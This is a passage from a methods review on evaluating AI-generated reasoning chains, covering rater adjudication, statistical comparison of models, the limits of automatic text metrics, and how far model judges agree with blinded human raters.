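| Rule for counting a claim as faulty | Faulty claims caught | Sound claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least two raters flag it | 74 of 100 | 25 of 900 |
| At least one rater flags it | 96 of 100 | 244 of 900 |

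The majority rule misses a quarter of the faults, while counting every flag produces far more false alarms than real faults. For source faithfulness, a good compromise is to have an adjudicator check every claim that any rater flagged, which in this example means reading 340 claims instead of 1,000. Because raters have to cite a passage for each label, the adjudicator can compare the evidence instead of counting votes. If only one rater of the kidney chain noticed "Blood pressure was normal on day 2", that rater is right despite being outvoted two to one.

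Many disagreements about inference quality have no such answer. One specialist may think that step 4 of the kidney chain overreaches and another that it fails, and both can give good reasons. James argues that such disagreement can be legitimate variation that a single label would hide. Reporting the distribution is better here, for example "two raters chose overreaches and one chose fails". If the analysis needs one label and the labels are ordered, the median works, even when three raters choose three different labels.

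Adjudication can make results depend heavily on one person's judgement, as in Zhong and colleagues' study, where a senior surgeon determined all the final scores. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues used a third physician only for the largest disagreements. Their two raters' totals differed on 125 of the 360 responses, mostly by one or two points. The third physician scored the 18 responses with gaps of three to eight points, and that score replaced the mean of the first two. This made little difference with so few cases, but it discarded both original ratings on the responses that were hardest to score. The median of all three scores would have used everyone's judgement.

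An adjudicator should not know which model wrote the chain or which rater gave which label. It also helps to record whether the raters disagreed because someone overlooked a passage, the rubric was unclear, or the case was a matter of judgement. If the rubric was often unclear, researchers may need to revise it and collect those ratings again.

### Comparing models when cases and raters repeat

When every model gets the same cases and the same people rate all the outputs, a difficult case tends to lower every model's score, and a strict rater lowers the score of every reasoning chain they read. Statistical tests that treat the ratings as independent will therefore usually give misleading results.

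In Yu and colleagues' study, each model had 42 answers with five ratings each, or 210 ratings. If ratings of the same answer correlate at 0.647, the 210 ratings carry about as much information as 210 / (1 + 4 × 0.647) = 59 independent ones. The plots in the discharge-note study show 270 ratings for each model set-up, but these come from only 30 patients. When comparing models' average ratings, rating more chains usually helps more than adding raters to the same chains. A study with a limited budget could have several people rate a subset of the chains to measure agreement, and one person rate each of the rest.

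The simplest way to deal with repeated ratings is to combine them first, so that each chain has one score. Researchers can then use a test that compares the models within each case:

- **Yes/no results:** Cochran's Q for three or more models, or McNemar's test for two.
- **Ordered scores:** the Friedman test, which ranks the models within each case and checks whether some consistently rank higher, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two models.

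With these tests, Yu and colleagues found clear differences between the six models in accuracy but not in safety. The share of safe answers ranged from 83.3% to 92.9% (p = 0.726). A study with 42 questions could easily miss a real difference of a few points, so this result isn't evidence that the models are equally safe.

Six models make 15 pairs, so comparing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would produce a false positive fairly often. Yu and colleagues adjusted for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Zhong and colleagues used Holm's method, which is stricter and limits the chance of getting any false positives at all.

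A p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference, so Zhong and colleagues also calculated intervals with a bootstrap. They drew 22 questions at random from their 22, allowing repeats, and kept all five chatbots' responses to each question they drew. They then recalculated the differences between chatbots and repeated the process 10,000 times. Drawing whole questions rather than single responses preserved the link between responses to the same question. On one measure of information quality, scored from 16 to 80, Grok averaged 7.3 to 11.2 points more than each of the other four chatbots, and none of the intervals for these differences included zero. But the researchers had chosen the questions to cover particular topics, so the intervals may not apply to other questions patients ask.

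A mixed-effects model is more flexible. In its simplest form, it treats each rating as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + case effect + rater effect + error

The case effect accounts for some cases being harder, and the rater effect for some raters being stricter. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues combined their raters' scores first, so they needed only the case effect. They added terms for language and for whether its effect differed between models. Qwen2.5 scored 6.73 points higher in English than in Polish (95% interval 4.69 to 8.78), while GPT-5's scores differed by −0.02 points (−2.06 to 2.03). If raters assign labels instead of scores, researchers can use a logistic or ordinal version of the statistical model.

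When different people rate different models, no analysis can fully separate differences between the models from differences between the raters. If Shin's rater H had scored one model and rater L another, the second could have looked 2.7 points better on a five-point scale only because L was more lenient. Having every rater score every model's chains largely removes this risk. If that is too much work, each rater should at least score an equal share of every model's chains. Researchers can then calculate the difference between the models separately for each rater. A difference that appears for only one rater is weak evidence about the models.

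## What automatic metrics compute and which failures they miss

Expert rating takes a lot of specialists' time, so many researchers supplement or replace it with automatic metrics, which are scores that software computes without a human reader. The failures a metric can detect depend on which texts it compares, and few metrics compare the same texts as raters do.

### Word overlap

The oldest metrics count the words that a model's text shares with a reference text, usually an expert's explanation. BLEU calculates the fraction of the model's short word sequences that also occur in the reference, and penalizes very short texts. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between.

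The simplest version counts single words (unigrams). Its F1 score, which balances precision and recall, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The scores below compare three statements with the seven-word reference "Blood pressure was normal on day 2". "Hypotensive" means having low blood pressure.

| Statement | Does the reference support it? | Shared words | Unigram F1 |
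|---|---|---|---|
| "Blood pressure was low on day 2" | No, contradicts it | 6 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| "He was not hypotensive" (about day 2) | Yes | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| "He was never hypotensive" | Only for day 2 | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 |

The false statement gets by far the highest score because it differs from the reference in only one word, even though that word makes it false. The metric also can't distinguish "not" from "never", although "never" covers days that the note doesn't mention. Counting longer sequences doesn't change the order. Four of the six two-word sequences in the false statement match the reference, while the other two statements have no matches.

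Word overlap can still detect a change of subject. A chain that never mentions contrast will share fewer words with a reference chain about contrast, so a low score may reflect an omission or, equally, different wording.

### Embedding similarity

Newer metrics are designed to recognize different wordings of the same idea. METEOR counts synonyms as matches. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its sentence. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. BLEURT is a language model trained on human ratings to predict how good a text is.

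These metrics should score "He was not hypotensive" higher than word-overlap metrics do. But they are still likely to score the false statement about low pressure highly, since six of its seven words match the reference and "low" and "normal" tend to appear in similar contexts. A high BERTScore therefore means that two texts are about similar things, but one may still contradict the other.

BERTScore values also tend to fall within a narrow range. Cho, Osvaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in materials science*, had nine experts score answers to 20 questions about making graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. Three of the experts scored each answer from 0 to 10 without knowing which system had written it. The average BERTScore, on the same scale, was 5.89, fairly close to the experts' average of 6.41. But the BERTScore values had a standard deviation of only 0.70, compared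 with 1.89 for the experts' scores. Only 24% of the experts' scores fell within one standard deviation of the BERTScore average (5.19 to 6.59).

A narrow range makes the raw scores misleading, since a difference of half a point is small on the experts' scale but large for BERTScore. Researchers could stretch the scale, so the narrow range isn't a fault in itself. A metric and the experts can also give similar average scores but rank the answers differently.

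### Why a reference chain can't reveal a mismatch

Any metric that only compares the model's chain with a reference chain misses conflicts between the chain and the model's answer, because the answer is not part of the comparison. Suppose a model's chain for the kidney case matches the reference word for word and concludes that contrast is the most likely cause. The chain's F1 is 1.00 whether the model's stated answer is "contrast" or "dehydration".

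Adding the answer to both texts hardly helps. If a 40-word chain matches the reference exactly, a wrong one-word answer lowers F1 from 1.00 to 0.98, the same as changing any other word. An answer that contradicts the chain can even raise the score. The original kidney chain argues for low pressure and never mentions contrast, but its stated answer is "contrast". Because that answer matches the reference, the text would score higher than if the model had given the answer it argued for.

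To detect a mismatch, a metric has to compare the chain's conclusion with the stated answer. A script may be able to do this for multiple-choice questions if the model always states its conclusion in the same form. Free-text answers are harder because the script would have to recognize the same answer in different words.

### How well text similarity tracks experts

The most direct evidence comes from MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions for which physicians wrote out the reasoning step by step. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected explanations from 12 models. Medical experts scored each explanation by the share of necessary steps it contained. The researchers compared these scores with BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BLEURT and BERTScore.

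For individual explanations, correlations between the metrics and the expert scores ranged from −0.17 to 0.45. Noise in the expert scores is unlikely to explain these low correlations, because scores from a model judge that had the physicians' steps correlated with the same expert scores at 0.68 to 0.87.

The metrics were no better at ranking the models. Kendall's tau between the metrics' rankings and the experts' ranged from −0.39 to 0. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so random ordering would give 0 on average. At −0.39, a metric's ranking matches the experts' on only about 20 of the 66 pairs, though with 12 models this could still be chance. BERTScore gave its highest average, 0.630, to Med42-70B, the model that the experts scored lowest. BLEURT ranked MedGemma-27B first, as the experts did, but its full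 ranking was still no better than chance. The models are from 2025 or earlier, but the metrics work the same way on newer ones.

These expert scores measure coverage, which is only part of what raters look for. One question is about the most likely bacterial cause of pneumonia in a patient hospitalized after a stroke. Llama-3.3-70B's explanation scored 2 out of 3 because it contained two of the three steps the physicians had listed. It also called a white blood cell count of 8,900 "slightly elevated", although that is normal for an adult. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, adding a false statement does not lower an explanation's score. A metric that matched these scores perfectly could therefore still miss source errors and conflicts between the reasoning and the answer.

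### Step alignment

ROSCOE, the 2022 suite of metrics mentioned earlier, was an early attempt to score individual steps. Many of its scores need no reference chain, because they compare the steps with the source text or with one another. Golovneva and colleagues calculate how well a step aligns with the source as follows:

alignment = (1 + highest cosine similarity between the step and any source sentence) / 2

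One of ROSCOE's faithfulness scores is the average alignment across all the steps, based on cosine similarity, which measures how close two embeddings are. A step whose best match has a similarity of 0 still gets 0.5. Step 2 of the kidney chain would probably get a high score, because the match is on subject matter, as with BERTScore, and the note has a sentence about blood pressure on day 2.

ROSCOE also has two scores for contradictions. One estimates the probability that each step contradicts each source sentence, then subtracts the highest of these probabilities from 1. It could catch step 2. The other does the same for pairs of steps. ROSCOE treats the final answer as the last step, so it could also catch a conflict between the chain and the answer, if the answer is a full sentence such as "Contrast is the likeliest cause". But this second score would also penalize a model for correcting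 itself, and it would miss the weak inference in step 4, which doesn't contradict anything before it.

Golovneva and colleagues tested ROSCOE on reasoning chains with planted errors and on chains that people had rated. They used Somers' D, here the probability that a metric scores a sound chain above a faulty one, minus the probability of the reverse. Somers' D for ROSCOE's alignment scores was 0.76 to 1.00 across six datasets with planted errors, and 0.34 to 0.58 across five datasets of real model output in which people had found errors. For ROUGE-L and BERTScore, it was negative on two of those five, so they tended to score the faulty chains higher.

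Even ROSCOE's results are best cases, because they are the highest values across several scores and error types. The perfect 1.00 came from chains in which the researchers had duplicated a step, an error that is easy for software to detect but was rare in the real chains. The most common error in the real chains was a missing step, and ROSCOE's score for missing steps needs a reference chain.

### Entailment models

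An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. These outcomes closely match the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "absent", so entailment models are better suited to measuring faithfulness to the source than similarity scores are.

Jacovi and colleagues used their REVEAL labels to test an entailment model with 11 billion parameters and several larger language models prompted with examples. The results are in macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The last column shows what a program would score by always choosing the most common label, calculated from the share of each label.

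| Task | Entailment model | Best prompted model | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paragraph support the step? | 88.4 | 85.9 | 43 |
| Does it support the step, contradict it or neither? | 55.0 | 70.7 | 27 |
| Does the step follow from earlier ones? | 47.3 | 77.6 | 44 |

The entailment model was the best at deciding whether a paragraph supported a step, even though most of its competitors were much larger. On inferences, it did little better than always answering "correct" would have. It often rejected sound inferences, which Jacovi and colleagues attribute to its training on simple factual claims. Strict entailment is also the wrong standard for most medical inferences, so an entailment model could reasonably answer "neither" even for a good argument that contrast is the most likely cause.

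The middle row matters for a rubric that distinguishes between claims the source doesn't mention and claims it contradicts. The entailment model gives a single score for how well the text supports a claim, which doesn't separate the two well. An entailment model with three outputs might do better.

These results are from 2024, and newer entailment models may handle inferences better. But the test included only chains that the annotators had mostly agreed on, so performance on disputed steps is probably worse.

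### Factual precision

FActScore, a metric from 2023, splits a text into single claims and calculates the share that a reference source, usually Wikipedia, supports. Raters check claims one at a time in a similar way, but FActScore's result depends heavily on the reference source. Wikipedia can support the claim that low blood pressure can injure the kidneys (step 3), but it has no information about this patient's blood pressure (step 2). If researchers use the hospital note as the source instead, the score measures source faithfulness. It still doesn't count omissions, so the dehydration chain described earlier would get full marks.

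Shin compared FActScore with a metric that checks claims against the evidence the model received. This metric, the Supported Faithfulness Score (SFS), gives each claim the following score for its best-matching passage, then averages the results:

claim score = similarity to the passage × (1 if the passage entails the claim, otherwise 0)

The two metrics gave opposite results on whether debate between copies of a model improves its reasoning. One kind of debate scored higher than the baseline, in which a single model answered directly, on FActScore (0.59 versus 0.32) but lower on SFS (0.213 versus 0.349). Shin attributes this to debate producing fluent text whose claims are individually true but have little to do with the evidence. That is plausible and, if correct, would be a serious problem for anyone using FActScore to rate reasoning from a source text.

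The comparison doesn't prove that SFS is the better measure, though, because Shin never tested it against human ratings. SFS also penalizes paraphrase, since a claim that the evidence fully supports gets only 0.4 if its similarity to the passage is 0.4. Because SFS checks one passage at a time, it could also reject "creatinine rose after the contrast", which depends on two sentences of the note.

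A very low SFS may also mean there was nothing to check. When Shin had copies of the model vote on an answer, SFS fell to 0.006 because the output was only a short verdict. A human rater would mark such an output "not rated", but the metric scores it almost the same as a chain full of invented facts.

Claim-based metrics also depend on which model splits the text into claims. When Shin used two different models, their sets of claims overlapped by only about half. SFS still ranked the three conditions in the same order. Shin takes this as evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter, but two random rankings of three items agree one time in six.

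Other claim-based metrics measure recall instead of precision. Cho and colleagues used one from a toolkit called RAGAS, in which a language model estimates how many of the reference answer's claims appear in the system's answer. The average score was 3.76 out of 10, far below the experts' 6.41. However, letting the systems look up research papers raised both scores by similar amounts. Gemini gained 0.52 points by the metric and 0.55 by the experts' ratings, while Qwen gained 1.03 and 1.00. With only 20 questions, the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that a metric can be useful for comparing systems even if its absolute scores are wrong.

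The table shows which dimensions each type of metric can register.

| Type of metric | Source faithfulness | Inference quality | Reasoning-answer alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, embedding similarity | Changes of subject, but often not false details | No | No |
| Step alignment (ROSCOE) | Off-topic steps and some contradictions | Only steps that contradict each other | Sometimes, if the answer is a full sentence |
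| Entailment model | Yes, especially whether the text supports a claim | Poorly in REVEAL | Possibly, if it compares the conclusion with the answer |
| Factual precision | Yes, if it checks claims against the source text | No | No |

### When accuracy improves and expert ratings don't

Some researchers measure clinical quality by the accuracy of individual decisions. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a small medical model on hospital records to recommend fertility treatment and explain its reasoning. One version learned from example cases, and a second had further training that rewarded correct decisions but not good reasoning.

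On 821 test patients, the second version had slightly higher average accuracy across three decisions (77.14% against 76.69%). Two specialists then rated both versions' responses to 100 cases without knowing which was which. They gave the first version slightly higher average scores for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08 out of 5) and treatment feasibility (4.21 against 4.09). Liu and colleagues call this a possible "alignment paradox", in which training improves a model's measured performance but makes its reasoning less acceptable to clinicians.

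The evidence for a paradox is weak because both differences are small. The gaps in the specialists' ratings were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.07 and 0.06). The second version's accuracy advantage was less than half a percentage point, and it was slightly worse at choosing the drug regimen and the starting dose. Those choices affect whether a treatment is feasible, so the specialists' preference may not conflict with the metrics. The specialists also found unsupported content slightly less often in the second version (15% of ratings against 18.5%).

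A case-by-case analysis is more useful to people who use a metric. Across individual cases, errors in the recommended dose had almost no correlation with the specialists' feasibility ratings (−0.11 for the first version and 0.09 for the second). Liu and colleagues conclude that the specialists judged the treatment plan as a whole. But the specialists agreed very little with each other (weighted kappa 0.05), so their ratings might not have correlated with any metric.

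### Testing a metric against human ratings

Before relying on a metric, researchers should test it on reasoning chains that people have already rated. They should choose the metric and the rating dimension in advance, since the best of 20 metrics will look good partly by luck. They should test a metric meant to measure source faithfulness against ratings of source faithfulness, because overall ratings also reflect other qualities.

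One way to test a metric is to correlate its scores with the average human ratings of individual chains. Researchers should do this separately for each model. If one model writes longer and better chains than another, a metric that only rewards length would correlate with the ratings when the two sets are combined, even if its scores didn't separate good chains from bad ones by the same model. Checking the metric against length directly also helps. Shin did this for SFS and found almost no correlation (−0.02).

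A second test is whether the metric ranks models in the same order as the raters. A metric can pass this test and fail the first, because errors on individual chains may cancel out in a model's average. Such a metric could help someone choose between models, but they shouldn't rely on it to decide which chains are safe to use. The ranking test is informative only with a good number of models, as Shin's three conditions show.

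Planted errors show what kinds of fault a metric can detect. For each sound chain, researchers can write one version with a single error and another with a harmless change of wording. A useful metric's score should drop clearly for the error and hardly at all for the new wording. Unigram F1 does the opposite in the blood pressure example. Researchers should report results separately for each type of error, so that success with duplicated steps doesn't hide failure with misread values. The test also has to include real errors, because ROSCOE performed much worse on them than on planted ones.

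Disagreement between raters limits how high any of these correlations can be. If the metric always gives the same text the same score, the highest correlation to expect is:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the human ratings)

REVEAL's annotators had an alpha of 0.46 for inferences. If we treat that as the reliability of one annotator, which is only approximate for labels of this kind, even a perfect metric would correlate at about 0.68 with one annotator's labels. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five annotators would have a reliability of 0.81, which would raise the limit to 0.90. A correlation of 0.60 is therefore close to the limit with one annotator but well below it with five.

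In the infertility study, the weighted kappa of 0.05 between the two specialists implies that a metric's correlation with their average rating could reach only about 0.31. The ratings were too unreliable to test whether dose accuracy matters to good treatment, so the near-zero correlations don't show that it is irrelevant.

Researchers need a cut-off score to sort chains into good and bad with a metric. Golovneva and colleagues found that no fixed set of cut-offs worked across datasets, for their own metrics or for the older ones. Each study therefore has to set its cut-off using some of its own rated chains, and test it on others.

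### Where metrics are useful

Despite these limits, metrics are fast enough to run on every output. In the MedThink-Bench study, the experts took an average of 3,708 minutes (about 62 hours) for work that all five similarity metrics completed in nine minutes. Metrics are also more repeatable, since human raters can tire or become stricter over time, while the same version of an entailment model should give the same text the same score next year. This makes metrics useful for detecting changes, such as a new version of a model adding more claims that the source doesn't support.

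Automatic metrics can also find gross source errors. A short script can list every number in a chain that doesn't appear in the source text. If a kidney chain gives the first creatinine value as 1.2 and that number isn't in the source, the script would flag it. It would also flag the results of correct calculations, so someone has to check the list, but that takes much less time than searching for wrong numbers by hand. An entailment model can similarly flag claims in words that the source doesn't support.

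Suppose a set of reasoning chains contains 2,000 claims about the source text, 100 of them unsupported. An entailment model correctly flags 80 of these and wrongly flags 190 of the other 1,900. Raters then check the 270 flagged claims instead of all 2,000, and they will find 80 of the 100 errors. To estimate how many errors the model missed, they also need to check a random sample of the unflagged claims. A sample of 200 would contain only about two of the 20 missed errors, so the estimate would be rough.

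Raters shouldn't know which claims the metric has flagged, since they may look harder at those and skim the rest. If their labels are also used to test the metric, knowing the flags would make the raters and the metric seem to agree more than they do.

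## Using model judges alongside blinded raters

Automatic metrics mostly miss bad inferences and mismatched answers. A model judge, a language model instructed to apply a rubric in place of a human rater, can check for both. It can compare a claim with the note, follow an argument from step to step and recognize the same answer in different words. But judges also make errors, some of which depend on how the rated model writes, so researchers need human ratings to determine how far to trust a judge.

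### Setting up a judge

A judge should get the same rubric as the human raters, including the decision rules, and the same evidence. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or from different instructions. It also shouldn't see anything that the raters don't, such as the name of the model that wrote the chain. For the three-dimension rubric above, the set-up could look like this:

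| Decision | What the judge sees | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Source faithfulness, for one claim | Source text and claim | Supported, absent, contradicted |
| Inference quality, for one step | Source text, question and chain | Holds, overreaches, fails |
| Alignment, for the whole chain | Question, chain and stated answer | Match, open, conflict |
| Omission, for one fact on the specialist's list | The fact and the chain | Used, not used |

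Each row is a separate request, because Sunkavalli found that asking for one dimension at a time halved the halo effect in model judges. For source faithfulness, the judge should also quote the passage it relied on, so a script can check that the quotation appears in the note.

Researchers can also give the judge a reference rationale, which is an expert's own reasoning about the question. Zhou and colleagues gave the judge physicians' lists of necessary steps for MedThink-Bench. This makes the task easier because the judge can check the reasoning against a list instead of working out the medicine. However, an expert has to write a rationale for every question, and the judge may mark down sound reasoning that uses different steps. It may also miss a false statement in reasoning that includes every listed step.

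It is safer to have a model judge assign named labels than a numerical score. In *SpatialChain*, Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate, from 0 to 1, the faithfulness of nine models' reasoning about where objects are in photographs. A correct answer counted as a "shortcut" if its reasoning scored 0.5 or less. By that rule, 45.3% of one model's correct answers were shortcuts, but with a cut-off of 0.4, only 0.3% would have been. Sousa and colleagues explain that a score of 0.5 typically went to reasoning that just restated the question, which human annotators also scored low. That is a fair reason to count those answers as shortcuts, but a label such as "restates the question" would have made the result independent of the cut-off.

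### The case for judges

The MedThink-Bench judge's scores had a correlation of up to 0.87 with the experts' scores, far higher than any text-similarity metric achieved. But the experts were scoring whether the reasoning covered the listed steps, so this shows only that a judge can check reasoning against a list much as experts do, not that it can find a bad inference without help.

The evidence on alignment is stronger, because the judge had no reference. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the question, the reasoning and the final answer, and asked for a single yes or no on whether the answer was consistent with the reasoning. They instructed it to ignore whether the answer was correct and, if the judgement changed during the reasoning, to use the final one. Its verdict matched the majority of the three human annotators on 551 of the 600 outputs (91.8%). The two models that wrote those outputs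 come from the same Qwen family as the judge, but the judge rated them more strictly than the annotators did, so there is no sign that it favoured them.

Model judges can also rank models in the same order as experts. In Harbrücker, Menge and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, five clinicians and a Mistral model used the same five-point scale to rate how closely treatment recommendations for 65 cases matched the decisions of a hospital's tumour board. The clinicians and the judge both ranked OpenAI's o1 above DeepSeek-R1. Weighted kappa between the judge's ratings and the clinicians' median rating was 0.647.

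But the judge avoided the ends of the scale. It rated 29.2% of o1's recommendations "completely consistent", the top score, compared with 53.8% for the clinicians, and it never gave the lowest score. Reporting only the judge's share of top scores would have made o1 look much worse than the clinicians thought it was. The judge and clinicians were much closer on the share scoring above 3 (81.5% and 76.9%).

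The other advantage of model judges is volume. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini mark 594,690 steps from mathematics solutions as sound or unsound, more than any panel of specialists could read. Having the model grade 1,000 of them a second time cost about 30 cents.

### Where judges and raters disagree

Some disagreements between model judges and human raters come from the instructions. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, asked five models to interpret remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the interpretations, and people rated 60 of them. One speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the speaker was astonished. People gave this interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness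 because the speaker hadn't said so explicitly. Another interpretation credited a speaker with extensive teaching experience based on a few words about being a maths teacher. The judge gave it 5, and people gave it 2.22.

A judge that behaved this way with reasoning chains would penalize sound inferences and reward chains that repeat the note. But the researchers picked these examples because the disagreement was so large, so they don't show how often it happens. The judge's rubric also checked for content that the context didn't support, while the human raters assessed whether the interpretation captured what the speaker meant. Under that rubric, marking down "astonished" was arguably justified.

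Han, Shin and colleagues recommend using model judges to eliminate weak models and human raters to choose among the rest. The judge and the human raters agreed on which two of the five models were worst, but two random rankings would agree on this one time in ten. The model that people rated best ranked only third with the judge. The judge's coherence score didn't help distinguish good interpretations from bad ones, since 59 of the 60 got full marks.

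In *SpatialChain*, the judge and the annotators had different evidence. Six annotators, who didn't know which model had written each chain or how the judge had scored it, looked at the photographs. The judge read a scene graph, a written list of the objects in a photograph and their positions. On 56 of the 198 chains in this check, the judge scored faithfulness low and the annotators scored it high. These chains mentioned fewer spatial relations than the ones the judge scored high, although they were about as long. Sousa and colleagues suggest that the judge scored chains by the relations on its list, while a person who could see the photograph found an argument reasonable even if it mentioned few of them. The same thing could happen in a clinical study if raters read the whole note and the judge got only a table of test results.

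The judge's faithfulness scores correlated with an individual annotator's at 0.488, slightly higher than the correlation between two annotators (0.443). The judge did about as well as another annotator would have, but the annotators weren't very reliable. By the square-root formula given earlier for testing metrics, a perfect judge would correlate with one of these annotators at about 0.67, so Sousa and colleagues' conclusion that the judge has reached the ceiling set by human agreement isn't quite right.

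A second judge, GPT-5.6, ranked the nine models similarly but was much stricter. It found shortcuts in 37% to 70% of each model's correct answers, while Claude found them in 19% to 58%. The rankings are mixed evidence on whether judges favour their own developer's models. GPT-5.4 had the third-lowest shortcut rate when Claude judged and the lowest when GPT-5.6 did, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked worse under Claude than under GPT-5.6.

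The most worrying disagreements depend on the form of the chain. When Murugaboopathy and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels, GPT-5-mini labeled slightly too many steps sound in the first fifth of a solution and far too few in the last fifth, where it labeled 59.9% of steps sound and the human annotators labeled 92.1% sound. It also under-rated computation and verification steps, and for steps longer than 200 characters its share of sound labels was about 30 percentage points too low. A model that writes long steps would therefore look worse than an equally sound model that writes short ones. A chain also tends to draw its conclusion in its last steps, as in step 4 of the kidney chain, so errors there matter most.

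Adding a second judge may not cancel such a bias. GLM-5.2, from a different developer, was closer to the human labels overall but also under-rated computation and verification steps. A much stronger judge might do better, since Claude Fable 5 found far more of the flaws in Sun, Yeo and colleagues' mathematics solutions than o1 did. But the comparisons with human ratings described here all used older or smaller judges than Fable 5, so they don't measure how closely the best current models match a blinded panel.

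### Whether judges do worst on the best outputs

Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, tested four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions, mostly about recovering from surgery. They used the ordinary model, a fine-tuned version, a version that could look up documents, and a fine-tuned version that could also look up documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored how faithful each answer was to a reference answer, and so did one clinician who didn't know which version had written it.

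The correlation between the judge and the clinician was 0.901 for the ordinary model but 0.734 for the version with both improvements. Prabha and colleagues suggest that agreement declined because the adapted systems were more complex. If so, judges would be least reliable for complex systems, which are the ones people most want to use.

However, the clinician's scores also varied less for the better systems. As with an ICC, that lowers the correlation even if the judge's errors stay the same size. If r is the correlation for the ordinary model and k is the new standard deviation divided by the old one, the expected correlation is:

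rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

| Version | Standard deviation of clinician's scores | Correlation expected from narrower range | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.64 | – | 0.901 |
| Extra training | 1.10 | 0.81 | 0.882 |
| Document lookup | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.821 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.734 |

The actual correlations are all higher than the formula predicts, so the narrower range is enough to explain the whole decline. The formula is only approximate here, because it assumes a linear relationship and these are rank correlations on a five-point scale. But the judge's average score was also within about 0.1 of the clinician's for every version, which suggests that the judge rated the better systems well.

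The judge's separate scores for hallucination are harder to explain. Their correlation with the clinician's scores was lowest for the version with extra training (0.725), even though the clinician's scores varied least for the version with both improvements, where the correlation was 0.813. Neither complexity nor a narrow range of scores explains this order. Having only one clinician also makes it impossible to separate the judge's errors from the clinician's inconsistency.

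### Correcting a judge's totals

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can correct its totals. These are the results for the 600 outputs in the alignment study:

| | Judge: consistent | Judge: inconsistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human majority: consistent** | 384 | 41 | 425 |
| **Human majority: inconsistent** | 8 | 167 | 175 |
| **Total** | 392 | 208 | 600 |

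Observed agreement between the judge and the human majority label is (384 + 167) / 600 = 0.9183. Agreement expected by chance is (425/600 × 392/600) + (175/600 × 208/600) = 0.5639. Kappa is therefore (0.9183 − 0.5639) / (1 − 0.5639) = 0.813. Pairs of human annotators had an average kappa of 0.882. The judge's kappa is lower even though it was measured against a majority label, which is usually more reliable than one person's, so the judge was probably somewhat less reliable than another annotator would have been.

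Kappa doesn't show which way the judge errs. For that, researchers need two rates:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of consistent outputs that the judge marks consistent: 384 / 425 = 0.904.
- **Specificity** is the share of inconsistent outputs that the judge marks inconsistent: 167 / 175 = 0.954.

The judge rarely misses a conflict, but it wrongly reports one in almost 10% of consistent outputs. When it labels a new set, the share it marks consistent comes from two groups, the consistent outputs it recognizes and the inconsistent ones it misses:

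judge's share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge marks 60% of a new set consistent, the corrected share is (0.60 + 0.954 − 1) / (0.904 + 0.954 − 1), or about 65%. Because the two rates, 0.904 and 0.954, are estimates from 600 human-rated outputs, the corrected share is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way, even if the new set is very large. With 100 human-rated outputs, the uncertainty would be about 6 points.

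The correction matters most when faults are rare, because false alarms then outnumber real faults, as they did with human graders of flawed solutions. If 5% of chains conflict with their answers, a judge with these error rates would flag 14%.

All of this assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new set. They could easily differ if the new chains are longer, come from another model or concern a different subject. Ordinary chains also lack the misleading openings that the researchers inserted into most of the alignment study's outputs. If the judge's sensitivity on the new set were only 0.80, a reported 60% would mean a true share of about 73%, but the formula would still give 65%.

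A safer method is to have people rate a random sample of the new set, then add the average difference between their labels and the judge's to the judge's result for the whole set. This avoids assuming that old error rates still apply. It is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, one of the methods that Murugaboopathy and colleagues test. For example, suppose the judge marks 60% of 5,000 chains consistent. In a random sample of 200 of those chains, the raters mark 66% consistent and the judge marks 59%. The corrected share is 60% + (66% − 59%) = 67%.

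How much human work this saves depends on the judge. With the error pattern in the alignment study, 100 human ratings plus the judge's labels on a very large set would give about the same precision as 260 human ratings alone. With GPT-5-mini's labels in *LUCID*, the same method would be less precise than using the human labels alone, because the judge disagreed with them on 21% of steps and only 8.4% of steps were unsound. More elaborate methods use the human labels to estimate how much weight to give the judge, which should prevent this.

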